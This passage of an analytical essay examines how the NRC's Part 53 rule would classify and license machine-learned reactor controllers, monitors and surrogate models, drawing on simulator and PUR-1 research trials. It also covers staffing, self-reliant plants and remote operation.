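| Older requirement | Its legal force | Closest counterpart in Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| General design criteria for protection systems | Binding for familiar water-cooled reactors, guidance for others | Functional design criteria that the applicant writes (53.410 and 53.420) |
| IEEE 603, through section 50.55a(h) | Binding unless the NRC authorises an alternative | NRC-accepted standards for SR equipment, "wherever applicable" (53.440(b)) |
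| Appendix B quality assurance | Binding for safety-related functions | Binding for SR equipment, selected parts for NSRSS equipment (53.460(b)) |
| Proof that innovative safety features work, section 50.43(e) | Binding | Proof for every design feature needed in licensing-basis events (53.440(a)(1)) |
| IEEE 7-4.3.2 and Regulatory Guide 1.152 | Guidance | A possible way to satisfy 53.440(b) |
| Policy on digital common-cause failure | Instruction to NRC staff | The same policy, alongside the rule on defence in depth (53.250) |

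### Proof by analysis, tests or experience

Section 53.440(a)(1), which contains the duty of proof mentioned earlier, lets the applicant use analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of them. This choice does not appear to be a new freedom for AI, since the NRC says the provision closely aligns with section 50.43(e) of the older rules. Under that section, an applicant with an innovative safety feature can rely on analysis, tests, experience or a combination, or can test a prototype plant instead. Part 53 applies much the same requirement to ordinary features as well as innovative ones.

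The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that every new reactor design should undergo full-scale prototype testing. The NRC refused to require it, adding that an applicant can partly make up for a lack of operating experience by setting up programmes to monitor and assess the plant once it runs. For a learned component, monitoring would supply evidence about everyday conditions, but a plant may run for decades without producing the rare conditions in which a protection system has to act.

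The applicant's proof must also account for "interdependent effects throughout the commercial nuclear plant" and the full range of conditions over the plant's life. Section 53.440(i) adds that the design and analysis must consider common systems, interfaces and interactions. These clauses cover much of what Criterion 24 covers. If a learned controller and a protection system share a temperature sensor, Part 50 specifies what must remain intact when that sensor fails. Under Part 53, the applicant has to identify the shared sensor, work out the effects of its failure and show that the plant would still meet its safety criteria. This gives an applicant with a good reason to connect the two systems some room to argue for it, but without Part 50's explicit requirement, a careless analyst is more likely to overlook the connection.

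### Which standards return

In the 2024 proposal, section 53.440(b) required applicants to design both SR and NSRSS equipment to consensus standards that the NRC had endorsed or otherwise found acceptable. Many commenters objected. The NEI pointed out that for much NSRSS equipment, the only endorsed standards were those for safety-related equipment. Applicants might feel obliged to use these, and would then have no reason to choose Part 53. Hybrid Power Technologies complained that endorsement was so slow that designers would be left with outdated standards.

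The NRC accepted part of this criticism and limited the final clause to SR equipment. Makers of NSRSS equipment may use commercial standards, which they identify in the application, and then add whatever special treatment the equipment needs. For learned components, this is probably the largest relaxation in the digital requirements, because the developer of an NSRSS controller doesn't have to wait for the NRC to endorse a standard for machine learning.

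The NRC kept the requirement that it accept any standard used for safety-related equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute had suggested allowing any standard sufficient to meet the design criteria. The NRC answered that Part 50 already incorporates some standards and that regulatory guides endorse many others.

Even so, the new clause is more flexible than section 50.55a(h). It names no standard or edition, so the NRC can accept a newer version of IEEE 603 without amending Part 53. The agency also kept the broad phrase "generally accepted consensus codes and standards" because some useful documents may come from bodies other than the recognised standards organisations. The NRC says Part 53 can also accommodate international standards, though it will assess each one in the context of the application.

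The words "wherever applicable" could cause an argument over trained models. An applicant might say that no accepted standard covers them, so the clause imposes no requirement. The NRC could reply that a trained model is still software running on a digital device, and that IEEE 603 and IEEE 7-4.3.2 cover such devices. The second reading seems stronger to me. Muhlheim and colleagues reasoned similarly under the older rules, arguing that AI must meet the requirements for instrumentation and control because it needs a digital platform. Under that reading, an applicant would have to meet the existing standards where they fit and explain, point by point, where they do not.

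### Quality assurance and special treatment

Section 53.460(b) requires the applicant to identify the conditions in which safety-related (SR) and non-safety-related but safety-significant (NSRSS) equipment must work, and to choose special treatments that give confidence that it will do so. For SR equipment, those treatments must include the applicable requirements of Appendix B. These include Criterion III and its test under the most adverse conditions, so a developer who found that test impossible under Part 50 would face it again under Part 53.

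For NSRSS equipment, the treatments may include selected parts of Appendix B when the applicant needs them to address performance requirements, reliability or "uncertainties". With a learned controller, most of the uncertainty concerns the model rather than the computer that runs it. An applicant could sensibly use the rule's flexibility to apply conventional commercial practice to the computer and stricter controls to the training data, the test set and any new version of the model.

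The treatments must also support the reliability assumed in the plant's risk analysis. If the analysis assumes that a learned controller fails once in 1,000 demands, the quality programme and tests must give confidence in roughly that rate. A higher assumed failure rate is easier to support, but the plant must then rely more on other equipment.

The rule does not specify how treatment of the two classes should differ. The NRC told commenters only that it expects different treatment where appropriate, which leaves much to be decided in each review.

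Part 53 may impose more requirements than before on control software in its middle class, the one for non-safety-related but safety-significant (NSRSS) equipment. Under Part 50, IEEE 603 and Appendix B largely do not apply to a controller outside the safety systems, although it must not endanger the protection system. Under Part 53, the same controller could be classed as NSRSS if it significantly affects risk. The applicant would then have to write functional design criteria for it, prove that it meets them and choose special treatments. Several commenters complained more generally that Part 53 extends to all NSRSS equipment some requirements that the older rules had mostly reserved for safety-related equipment. The NRC softened a number of these provisions, including those on standards, fire protection and the qualification of materials, but it still requires applicants to prove that the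 equipment meets its design criteria.

I think this is a fair trade for AI. Applicants who claim no safety credit for a controller can often design the plant so that safety depends little on it. Those who do claim credit have to produce evidence, but the controller does not automatically have to meet every requirement for a protection system.

Cybersecurity adds a separate set of digital requirements. Applicants under Parts 50 and 52 follow section 73.54 of the regulations, while Part 53 plants have their own provision, section 73.110. The NRC confirmed in its replies that section 73.110 covers digital equipment with safety, security or emergency functions. Its accompanying guidance sorts this equipment by importance, and a plant may get some credit for performing a critical function by other means. Being outside the SR class therefore does not by itself exempt a learned component from security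 review.

### What the rule and the NRC say about AI

Part 53's design and analysis requirements do not mention AI, software or digital systems. The closest provision is section 53.440(n)(4), which requires the applicant to decide how to divide safety functions among human action, automation and various kinds of safety feature. "Automation" could cover either a neural network or a simple switch, and the clause does not favor either.

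The NRC received suggestions to write particular digital technologies, such as digital twins, into the rule. Gurdziel wanted "digital software/controls" added to section 53.800(a)(4), which allows plants that need no credited human action to rely on inherent characteristics or on engineered protections against human failure. The NRC refused because it wanted "highly robust mechanisms", and digital controls as a general category would not meet that intent. A particular digital system might still qualify as an engineered protection, but the applicant would have to show that it is robust.

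In the Oak Ridge review, written while Part 53 was still a draft, Muhlheim and colleagues examined how the older regulations would apply to AI in design, operation, maintenance and other work. They found that the framework did not explicitly address AI or autonomous control, and concluded that the requirements would depend on what the AI was used for. AI in a protection function would have to meet the requirements for safety systems, while AI in a non-safety system might fall outside the licensing basis unless its failure or false information could affect a safety system.

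The review divided AI's possible roles into advice, control and communication. For a model that advises operators, a reviewer would look at the quality of the information, its uncertainty and the harm that a wrong answer could do. A model that shares or takes over control would require more evidence about its effect on the plant. A model that transmits safety data would raise questions of independence and isolation between systems. The review also recommended looking at a system's complexity, which affects how well anyone can predict its behaviour. It suggested that plants with a high degree of passive safety would be good candidates for AI.

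All the uses of AI they found at nuclear plants in 2023 were non-safety uses, and they expected the first applications to be mainly advisory. They also warned that a model goes out of date when its data do. They generally preferred new guidance to new regulations, because they thought guidance would encourage development without adding uncertainty. Part 53 takes a similar approach, which only works if the guidance is issued.

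The NRC has made some progress, publishing a paper on principles for AI with the Canadian and British regulators in September 2024 and a final report on gaps in its regulatory framework for AI the following month. Nuclear Engineering International describes one gap in the guides on testing before a plant starts up. Those guides recommend particular systems to test, but AI in a safety system would need full testing that includes software malfunctions and fail-safe design, and possibly extra tests to support the hazard and risk analyses. Another gap is that the guides on keeping control rooms habitable become harder to apply if a plant runs autonomously.

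The agency followed this with a strategic plan in September 2025 and public workshops that month and in September 2026. Its web page, NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", under an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to the page, the agency expects to oversee AI-enabled plant monitoring. Its list of accomplishments includes the plan, the latest workshop and a steering committee, but no guide to licensing a learned component.

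A developer can test the NRC's position before submitting a full reactor application. In its reply on consensus standards, the NRC said that anyone can ask it to review a standard separately, for example through a topical report. Such a report covers a single technical subject, and later applications can cite it. A company could use one to propose how it would specify, train and test one kind of model for one kind of job.

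## What AI control and monitoring has been tried on reactors, and how would Part 53 classify it?

Most of the evidence that a developer could put in such a report comes from simulators. Engineers have explored neural networks for reactor control since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025). Physical trials, however, are recent and have used small research reactors. The experiments still help with classification because they show which jobs engineers want to give learned components and how those components go wrong.

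### An accident on a simulated EBR-II

*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes NAMAC, a system that advises operators during an accident. The researchers tested it on a computer simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that shut down in 1994.

In the test, one of the two main coolant pumps slows to half speed over 50 seconds. Less sodium flows past the fuel, and the fuel heats up. The operators can compensate by speeding up the other pump, but no sensor measures the temperature at the centre of the fuel. A small neural network therefore estimates it from three sodium temperatures. A second network predicts its peak for each possible setting of the healthy pump. Ordinary code generates the settings and ranks them by how far the predicted peak stays below a limit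 of 685°C. If no setting keeps the fuel below the limit, NAMAC recommends shutting the reactor down.

The researchers trained the networks on 1,024 simulated accidents, each 200 seconds long. Ten seconds after the pump began to slow, NAMAC recommended running the other pump at 150 per cent of its normal speed. The fuel peaked at 655.5°C with that advice and 698.8°C without it.

During those first ten seconds, the first network's temperature estimate was off by as much as 13°C, almost as much as the 13.8°C overshoot that NAMAC was meant to prevent. The test conditions were favourable. The sensors had no errors, the simulator paused while NAMAC calculated, and the same program produced the training data and simulated the plant. Lin and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the networks' own errors. That is sensible for a first test, but it leaves out every difference between the simulator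 and a real reactor.

NAMAC was then tested on variations of the accident. When the pump slowed at the same rate as in training, but for a different length of time and to a different final speed, NAMAC correctly predicted which cases would stay safe. When the pump slowed more gently, it wrongly rejected a few safe cases. When the pump slowed faster, it predicted a safe outcome for a significant share of the unsafe cases. Operators most need good advice in severe accidents, which are also the most likely to fall outside the training data.

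For these tests, the researchers switched off a NAMAC safeguard that recommends a shutdown if the fuel temperature departs too far from the prediction. The safeguard would probably catch many of the errors, but it takes the fuel temperature from the first network, so it could miss an error that both networks inherited from the simulator.

### Controllers that follow demand

Grid operators increasingly want nuclear plants to vary their output with demand, which engineers call load following. The usual automatic controller for this is a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which calculates each correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

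*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) compares a PID controller with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. Both were tested on a simulated Holos-Quad, a gas-cooled reactor small enough for a shipping container. Eight rotating drums control the reactor's power by turning a neutron-absorbing surface towards or away from the core.

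The learned controller tracked demand more closely than PID in short manoeuvres, but PID did better over 300 minutes. On that timescale xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, has a large effect on power. The learned controller still stayed within 1 per cent of the target, although it had trained only on short runs. When the researchers added random noise to the power readings, the learned controller had smaller errors than PID and used less control effort.

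Tunkle and colleagues take the 300-minute result as evidence that the controller generalises well. That inference is reasonable but limited, because the long runs used the same equations as the short ones. Those equations treat the core as a single point, so the runs cannot show whether an uneven set of drum positions would overheat one side of it. The simplification is hard to avoid, because reinforcement learning needs so many trials that detailed simulation would take too much computing time.

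Developers can avoid running a slow physics simulation throughout training by using a surrogate, a faster model that has learned to imitate it. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) did this for a design inspired by Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor. The task was to find the right control drum positions as the fuel aged, not to follow demand in real time. A controller trained with one algorithm kept the chain reaction within about one part in 10,000 of exactly self-sustaining and spread the power almost evenly around the core. One trained with another algorithm for the same task broke the limit on uneven power at some stages of the fuel's life. A reviewer would therefore want details of how the developer trained the model as well as its intended function.

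*A reinforcement learning approach to augment conventional PID* (2025) adds a learned signal to a conventional PID controller. The combination performed well when the learned signal disappeared and less well when it stuck at one value. In both cases the PID controller kept the system stable and eventually brought it back to a steady state. This evidence is useful for a licence application because it shows what happens after the learned part fails. A signal that keeps changing in a plausible but wrong way would be a harder test.

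Two papers from October 2026 train a neural network to copy a slower conventional controller. That controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best sequence of actions for the period ahead. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) attributes the method's limited practical use to its heavy computation. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) applies the copying approach to a simplified model of a pressurised-water reactor. The controller receives the turbine's power 30 minutes ahead and decides when to add boron, which absorbs neutrons, or to dilute it. On the modelled plant, a human operator carries out these actions.

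Researchers were already training networks on the output of predictive controllers in the early 1990s, according to Tunkle and colleagues. The approach is attractive for licensing because a reviewer can compare the copy with the original case by case. But a plain copy has only learned to imitate actions that respected the original's limits, and it doesn't check those limits each time it calculates an action, as the original does. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* treats strict respect for the core's safety limits as essential for a real-time controller. A small average copying error would not show that the copy always stays within those limits.

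### Trials on Purdue's research reactor

PUR-1 is a low-power reactor in a pool of water at Purdue University in Indiana, and the first reactor the NRC licensed to run with fully digital instrumentation and control. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how researchers adjusted its power from Idaho Falls in July 2026. They began with a conventional digital control loop and then added a reinforcement learning model. The system smoothed out small power fluctuations by moving an auxiliary rod, and nobody at the site had to move a control rod by hand.

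A learned controller has now acted on a real chain reaction, with real sensors and real delays. The announcement gives no figures for tracking error or running time, and it does not compare the learned model with the conventional loop. Heat is also easy to manage at PUR-1. In an earlier experiment there, the water near the surface of the pool warmed by about 1°C in five hours. The trial therefore provides little evidence about controlling a power reactor, where removing heat is much harder.

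*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Purdue team keeps its software separate from the reactor's own controls. Data leave the reactor through a one-way link. The software sends commands to a separate testbed in the pool, whose rod contains indium foils and makes only small changes to the reaction. It does not control the reactor's own rods or safety systems. The team could therefore show that the experiment was safe without showing much about the learned model.

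Theos and colleagues also checked their digital twin, the live computer model of the reactor, against measurements. They raised the reactor from zero to 10 per cent power, then to 65 per cent, returned it to zero, and repeated the cycle. The predicted power differed from the measured power by 9.2 per cent on average, which just met their target of more than 90 per cent accuracy. They attribute most of the difference to possible errors in calibrating the rods and to errors passing from one model to the next. Their recorded data contained missing values and sudden outliers, which are more troublesome than the random noise in the Holos-Quad simulations.

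Purdue plans to go beyond steadying the power. In slides from March 2026, Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describes a semi-autonomous system that identifies the plant's state and then considers only actions that fixed rules allow. A learned model forecasts the result of each action, a scoring system picks the best one, and a final check excludes any action that would break a safety constraint. The fixed rules still apply if the learned model is wrong, but the final check relies on the forecast, so a bad forecast could let an unsafe action through.

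### Monitoring and maintenance

Learned monitors are a less ambitious use of AI because they don't operate the plant's controls, and some of their reported results are very good. An algorithm from Purdue and Argonne National Laboratory predicted changes in PUR-1's neutron flux with an average error below 1 per cent, according to Purdue University's *Engineers develop faster, more accurate AI algorithm for improving nuclear reactor performance*. In another project, researchers used live PUR-1 data to test how well various models could distinguish abnormal cybersecurity states from normal ones. The NRC published the resulting report, according to Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*.

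Chatzidakis warns that a shortage of abnormal data can limit what such a detector achieves. A well-run plant produces years of normal readings and very few failures, so the developer often has to simulate faults or create them on purpose.

False alarms are another difficulty, even when the error rate per reading is small. Theos and colleagues give the example of an alarm threshold with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A detector with that threshold that checks one signal every second will raise about 180 false alarms an hour. Their detector uses a physical model, but the arithmetic is the same for a learned one. The Purdue team can combine alarms over time to separate brief disturbances from persistent ones, but this delays the warning.

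Commercial operators use machine learning for tasks further removed from running the reactor. Theos and colleagues mention that the utility Exelon trained a language model on old incident reports to identify ways equipment fails. This fits what Muhlheim and colleagues found in 2023, that nuclear plants were using AI only for non-safety purposes. The PUR-1 results do not apply directly to predictive maintenance at these plants, because their large pumps and turbines wear out in ways that cannot be observed at a small pool reactor.

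### Four jobs and their likely classes

The classes below are inferences from what an applicant would rely on each model to do.

| Job of the learned model | Likely class | Main proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance, with no safety role | Non-safety-significant | None specific to the model, provided that no safety claim depends on it |
| Supervising reactor power | NSRSS, or non-safety-significant if its errors barely affect risk | Analysis of the events its errors could start, plus proof that it meets its design criteria if it is NSRSS |
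| Deciding when to trip the reactor | SR | Proof of performance in design-basis accidents, with accepted standards and Appendix B quality assurance |
| Replacing a physics code in the safety analysis | None, because it is not plant equipment | Qualification for its range of use |

The maintenance predictor is the easiest of these to license, but only while it remains an extra source of information. If it wrongly recommends replacing a bearing early, the operator wastes a bearing. It is no longer just an extra source if the operator starts to skip inspections because the model has found nothing wrong.

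In the earlier loss-of-grid example, the diesel generators failed to start 1 time in 100. Suppose their faults build up unnoticed between tests, so the chance of failure is proportional to the time between tests. If the operator trusts the model and extends that time from three months to twelve, but the model misses the faults, the generators will fail 4 times in 100. The frequency of core damage in that sequence then rises from 0.0000165 to 0.000066 a year, about two-thirds of the NRC's objective for the whole plant.

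Section 53.450(b)(6) requires applicants to use their risk analysis in setting operating measures that keep SR and NSRSS equipment reliable. A model that sets the test schedule for a safety-significant generator is part of such a measure. The applicant would have to justify relying on the model, even if it runs on an office computer and doesn't control any equipment.

### A controller that can start an accident

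A supervisory controller sets targets, such as the reactor's power over the next hour, and simpler controllers move the rods and valves to reach them. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) proposes a learned supervisory controller that also accounts for the health of the plant's equipment. The protection system can meet the 25 rem limits, so the applicant probably wouldn't rely on this controller to meet them, and it would be outside the SR class.

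Section 53.450(b)(5), in the eCFR text, requires the applicant to look for events that put demands on the plant's control and safety systems, wherever a failure of those systems could let radioactive material escape. These include events that begin with equipment failures inside the plant, however that equipment is classified. At Browns Ferry, for example, a control error forced the protection system to act when software cut the feedwater pumps' speed.

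Suppose, using invented figures, that a conventional controller wrongly raises power to a dangerous level once in 50 years, and that the protection against this fails 1 time in 1,000. The two failures coincide 0.00002 times a year. If an applicant instead installs a learned controller that makes the same mistake once in five years, the combined frequency rises to 0.0002 a year, even though the protection system is just as reliable. Under the NEI 18-04 method, the sequence moves from the beyond-design-basis category to the design-basis category, and the target dose falls from about 70 rem to about 15 rem.

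This suggests a practical way to classify the controller. If the plant meets its risk objectives even when the analyst assumes frequent and badly timed controller errors, the controller can probably stay non-safety-significant. If the plant meets them only when errors are rare, the applicant is relying on the controller to make few errors. The applicant would then struggle to argue that the controller performs no risk-significant function, so NSRSS is the more likely class.

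Results like those for the Holos-Quad would be a reasonable start toward showing that an NSRSS controller meets its design criteria during normal load following. They would need support from more detailed simulations, tests on the actual control hardware, and trials with stuck, missing and drifting sensors.

The deterministic analysis may also have to include a controller's mistake. Section 53.450(f) requires the applicant to choose design-basis accidents that could cause doses above the 25 rem limits if nothing stopped them. An unwanted withdrawal of control rods might qualify. In that analysis, the applicant cannot rely on a controller outside the SR class, but should not assume that the controller stops operating either. It may keep withdrawing the rods because its readings still indicate a need for more power.

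### A learned element in the trip system

The reactor trip system is the part of the protection system that shuts the reactor down. If an applicant relies on a learned element to order that shutdown in a design-basis accident, the element is SR and is subject to all the standards, quality requirements and conservative analysis for that class.

NAMAC's first network estimates the temperature at the centre of the fuel, which is more directly relevant to safety than the temperature of the sodium some distance away. A trip based on that estimate might act sooner or avoid unnecessary shutdowns.

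An engineer normally sets the trip point by subtracting an allowance for measurement error from the safety limit. If the limit is 685°C and the estimate is never wrong by more than 13°C, the trip point should be no higher than an estimated 672°C, and lower still to allow for the time the shutdown takes. But the 13°C figure comes from one simulated accident inside the training range. Lin and colleagues found that errors in both networks depended strongly on how well the training data covered the case. For an accident outside that range, the engineer has no comparable figure to subtract, and a larger allowance chosen by guesswork would be hard to call conservative.

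The applicant could try to define the range in advance, show that every relevant design-basis accident falls inside it, and find the worst error anywhere in that range. This might be feasible for a network with three inputs, but with hundreds of inputs it looks close to impossible by testing alone. The PUR-1 trial is not a precedent, because the team left the reactor's safety systems in full control.

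### Surrogate models in the safety analysis

A learned surrogate for a detailed simulation may affect a plant's licence more than any of the controllers, even if it is never installed there. The neutron calculations for PUR-1 originally took about two hours each. Theos and colleagues cut that to about 18 minutes, and their surrogate gives an answer in less than a second. An applicant could use a similar surrogate to examine far more accident sequences than the original code could handle.

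Section 53.450(d) requires computer codes that model physical behaviour in the analysis of licensing-basis events to be qualified for their range of use. It does not distinguish between codes that solve physical equations and codes that have learned to imitate the solutions, so a surrogate that predicts neutron flux or fuel temperature for such an analysis should need the same qualification. A language model that sorts maintenance records would not need it, because it does not model physical behaviour.

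The PUR-1 figures show why comparing a surrogate with the code that generated its training data isn't enough to qualify it. Theos and colleagues trained a network on about 2,500 simulations to predict the neutron flux throughout the core from the rod positions. They compared its predictions with the simulations and with measurements from small gold foils that they had irradiated in the reactor.

| Comparison | Average difference |
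|---|---|
| Surrogate against the physics code, whole flux field | 3.62% |
| Physics code against the gold foils | 6.75% |
| Surrogate against the gold foils | 17.81% |

The surrogate agrees very closely with its parent code but much less closely with the reactor measurements. The last figure is also well above the sum of the other two. Part of the reason may be that the foils were at the edge of the core. The surrogate made its largest errors, up to 70 per cent in places, near the rods, the neutron source and the boundaries of the field. An average over the whole field hides these errors. The flux is low in many of those places, so the errors may matter little for the hottest fuel, but an applicant would have to show that for the particular quantity in its safety case.

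An applicant could also use the surrogate only to search for the worst cases and then recalculate those with the qualified code, so that the final doses come from the better-understood tool. The surrogate's results would still determine which cases were recalculated, so the applicant would need evidence that the search had not missed a worse one. Running the qualified code on a random sample of the rejected cases would help, though a sample can easily miss a small cluster of bad ones.

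Section 53.450(d) probably does not apply to a surrogate that a developer uses only to train a controller, as in the eVinci-like study, because training is not an analysis of licensing-basis events. But reinforcement learning trains the controller to take whatever actions score well, including those that work only because the surrogate is wrong. If the developer then tests the controller on the same surrogate, those actions will appear to work. To satisfy section 53.440(a)(1), a controller in the NSRSS or SR class would need to be tested against a separate, better-validated model or a real reactor.

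## Can automation replace reactor operators under Part 53?

NAMAC only advised its operators, and the Purdue trial left the reactor's own safety systems in control. Some developers want automation to do much more, so that a plant can run with a very small crew or nobody on site. Part 53 allows automation to do nearly all of a reactor operator's work, including responding to accidents. It still requires a licensed person who can monitor the plant and shut it down, but that person doesn't have to be on site.

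### From fixed crews to staffing plans

Under Parts 50 and 52, section 50.54(m) sets the minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. The NRC said in its replies to comments that Part 50 assumes a single way of running a plant. Part 53 has no counterpart to section 50.54(m). Instead, the applicant writes a staffing plan, the NRC approves it along with the operating licence, and the company must then maintain the staffing in the plan.

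The plan depends on how the applicant assigns the safety functions. Section 53.730(d), in eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026), requires the applicant to describe how it will assign them to human action, automation, active or passive safety features, or inherent characteristics. A motor-driven pump is an active feature, and a tank that drains by gravity is a passive one. An inherent characteristic might be a chain reaction that slows as the fuel heats up.

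eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026) defines automation very broadly, as "a device or system that accomplishes (partially or fully) a function or task". An applicant can therefore assign a safety function to a learned component without seeking an exemption from the staffing rules, but the component must still meet the design requirements for its class.

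If a plant relies on its operators for safety, the applicant must show that the proposed crew is sufficient in every mode of operation, using human factors engineering, the study of how people and equipment work together. NRC staff review the staffing plan using *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), which builds on older guidance for exemptions from section 50.54(m). Applicants will probably face many of the questions that an exemption request would have raised, but they no longer have to justify departing from a fixed number of operators.

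One role does have a fixed qualification. The plan must explain how operators can reach someone with engineering expertise, defined as a person who knows the plant and has either a relevant bachelor's degree or a Professional Engineer's licence. This person can be off site. The NEI opposed the degree requirement, but the NRC kept it because operators may face a situation that their training and procedures don't cover. A language model could help this person look things up but could not fill the role. The restriction makes some sense, since a situation missing from the procedures may well be missing from the model's training data too.

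New York's state energy research authority called the staffing provisions ambiguous and feared that the public would struggle to tell what each plant had committed to. The NRC replied that approved staffing plans will vary by plant but will be public.

### Five tests for doing without human action

Part 53 divides plants into two classes. A self-reliant-mitigation facility meets its safety criteria without credited human action, meaning action that the safety case relies on. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility. The NRC decides a plant's class when it approves the operating licence or combined licence. To qualify as self-reliant, a design must pass all five tests in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026).

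| Test in section 53.800(a) | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety criteria | The plant meets the 25 rem limits and its risk objectives without relying on people to mitigate events |
| 2. Risk analysis | The results for all the analysed events are acceptable without human action |
| 3. Allocation of functions | No function required for safety relies on credited human action |
| 4. Robust features | The plant's response relies only on features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that would not credibly need manual operation after equipment failures |
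| 5. Defence in depth | Appropriate defence in depth needs no important human action |

The gas-cooled reactor described earlier has a main cooling system and a backup. If an operator has to open a valve to start the backup, the plant fails the first three tests. The designer could instead hold the valve shut with an electromagnet, so that the valve springs open when power fails. Then no operator has to act, but a maintenance worker might leave a second valve in the same pipe closed. To pass the fourth test, the designer could add an interlock that prevents the reactor from starting while the second valve is closed.

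The fifth test was originally stricter. Jesse Seymour, commenting as an individual, said the proposed wording seemed to require every layer of defence to be independent of people, which he considered excessive and probably impractical. He suggested requiring one such layer for each safety function. The NRC didn't adopt his wording, but it changed the test so that only *important* human actions count against the plant. An operator may still provide an extra layer that the safety case doesn't need.

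The NEI also argued that few plants could pass an open-ended test, and proposed a limit of 72 hours without human action. The NRC refused to set a number, so the analysis has to follow each event to a defined end state without credited human action, however long that takes. Suppose a plant cools itself from a water tank that somebody must refill on the fourth day. It would pass a 72-hour test, but it would fail the NRC's test if the fuel would overheat without the refill.

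A plant's class depends on whether it relies on its operator for safety, not on how automated it is. The NRC called this the key question when Hybrid Power Technologies complained that the staffing rules ignored how automated future reactors would be. If one rare accident requires an operator to start a pump, the plant is interaction-dependent, even if machine-learned controllers run it every day. A plant can still be self-reliant when its operators adjust its power by hand, if the fuel cools itself in every analysed event.

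### Who runs a self-reliant plant

An interaction-dependent plant needs operators and senior operators individually licensed by the NRC. A self-reliant plant uses generally licensed reactor operators. The general licence in eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) covers anyone who works in a position that may involve using the controls and who observes the licence's conditions. Operators don't apply for it, and the company reports their names to the NRC once a year.

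These operators still have to train, pass examinations and comply with drug and alcohol rules, but they face no specific medical requirements. The NRC approves the training and examination programmes, though not each examination. The operators' duties include understanding plant data, evaluating emergencies, sending out maintenance workers and notifying the authorities.

The NEI doubted that this would reduce paperwork enough to justify the effort. The NRC pointed to its analysis of the proposed rule, which estimated savings of about $2 million for a facility that uses generally licensed operators.

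New York's energy authority, by contrast, objected that these operators should have much the same licences and medical standards as other nuclear operators. The NRC replied that they are not expected to perform safety functions, so lighter oversight is appropriate. That is reasonable if the plant actually passes the five tests. But if the NRC wrongly puts a plant in the self-reliant class, the plant will depend on operators whose health nobody was required to check.

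The company must also make sure its design continues to pass the tests. A modification that introduced an important human action could therefore affect the plant's staffing as well as its equipment.

### Work that automation cannot take over

Under section 53.740(c), a company may let only licensed operators manipulate the controls, with exceptions for supervised trainees and a few others. The rule defines controls as apparatus that directly affects the reactor's power or reactivity (a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away). Only an individual can hold an operator's licence, so a neural network can't become a licensed operator.

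This regulation doesn't seem to stop a neural network from moving control rods, because it restricts "anyone", which naturally means people. Part 53 also lets applicants assign safety functions to automation and lets a plant change its output automatically. Those provisions would make little sense if only a person could cause a control rod to move.

The harder question is whether unlicensed people may give instructions to an automated controller. Radiant, a reactor developer, envisaged an unlicensed person choosing among a few normal operating "states" or "modes", without directly adjusting the power or making safety decisions. The NRC said this may be permissible if the person does not operate anything that counts as a control and a licensed operator monitors the plant during any action that may affect reactivity.

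Much then depends on what "directly" means. If an unlicensed worker presses a button marked "60 per cent" and a learned controller decides how to move the drums, the company could argue that the button affects power only indirectly. The argument is weaker if the controller carries out whatever the worker types. The NRC did not settle which cases count as direct.

Several other tasks also require a licensed person:

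- The staffing plan for a self-reliant plant must provide enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually, and someone must be responsible for the plant at all times.
- Under section 53.730(b)(8), licensed operators at both classes of plant must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are.
- In an emergency, a company may depart from its licence conditions to protect the public, but a senior operator or generally licensed operator has to approve this first. (After a plant closes permanently, a certified fuel handler can do so too.)
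- A licensed person must directly supervise fuel loading and have no other duties at the time, unless the plant is refuelling while at power.

The emergency provision limits autonomy considerably because an automated system can act within the licence but cannot authorise itself to break a licence condition, even when following it would be dangerous. The designer has to anticipate such cases or ensure that the system can contact a person in time.

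Some of the NRC's reasons for requiring licensed people come from statute. The agency rejected a proposal for companies to certify their own operators because the Atomic Energy Act requires uniform conditions for operator licences. The Act defines an operator as an individual who manipulates the controls, so it may allow a plant where nobody does, although Part 53 does not allow one.

### Operating from a distance

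Neither class of plant is required to have a conventional, crewed control room. *Human-System Interaction in NRC's Risk-Informed Framework for Advanced Reactors* (Green, Buchanan and D'Agostino, 2025) lists "potential remote/autonomous operation" among the possibilities for self-reliant plants. All three authors are NRC staff, but their slides present their own views and describe the draft rule.

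The economic attraction of automation is lower staffing costs. Filling one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before any allowance for holidays or training. That is a heavy cost for a very small reactor. If one person could watch ten reactors at once, each reactor would need less than half a worker. The saving matters most for microreactors, for which the NRC proposed a separate rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 May.

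The NEI, supported by the power company NextEra Energy, asked the NRC to allow operation of several remote plants from one centre, and to license operators for a specific reactor design as well as for a location. The NRC agreed to part of the request. An operator can hold a licence for several comparable reactors that belong to the same company, even in different places. The NRC changed section 53.785(b) to make clear that an individual licence can cover more than one facility. It refused to license people for a design, because two companies with identical reactors may have different procedures, training and reporting lines.

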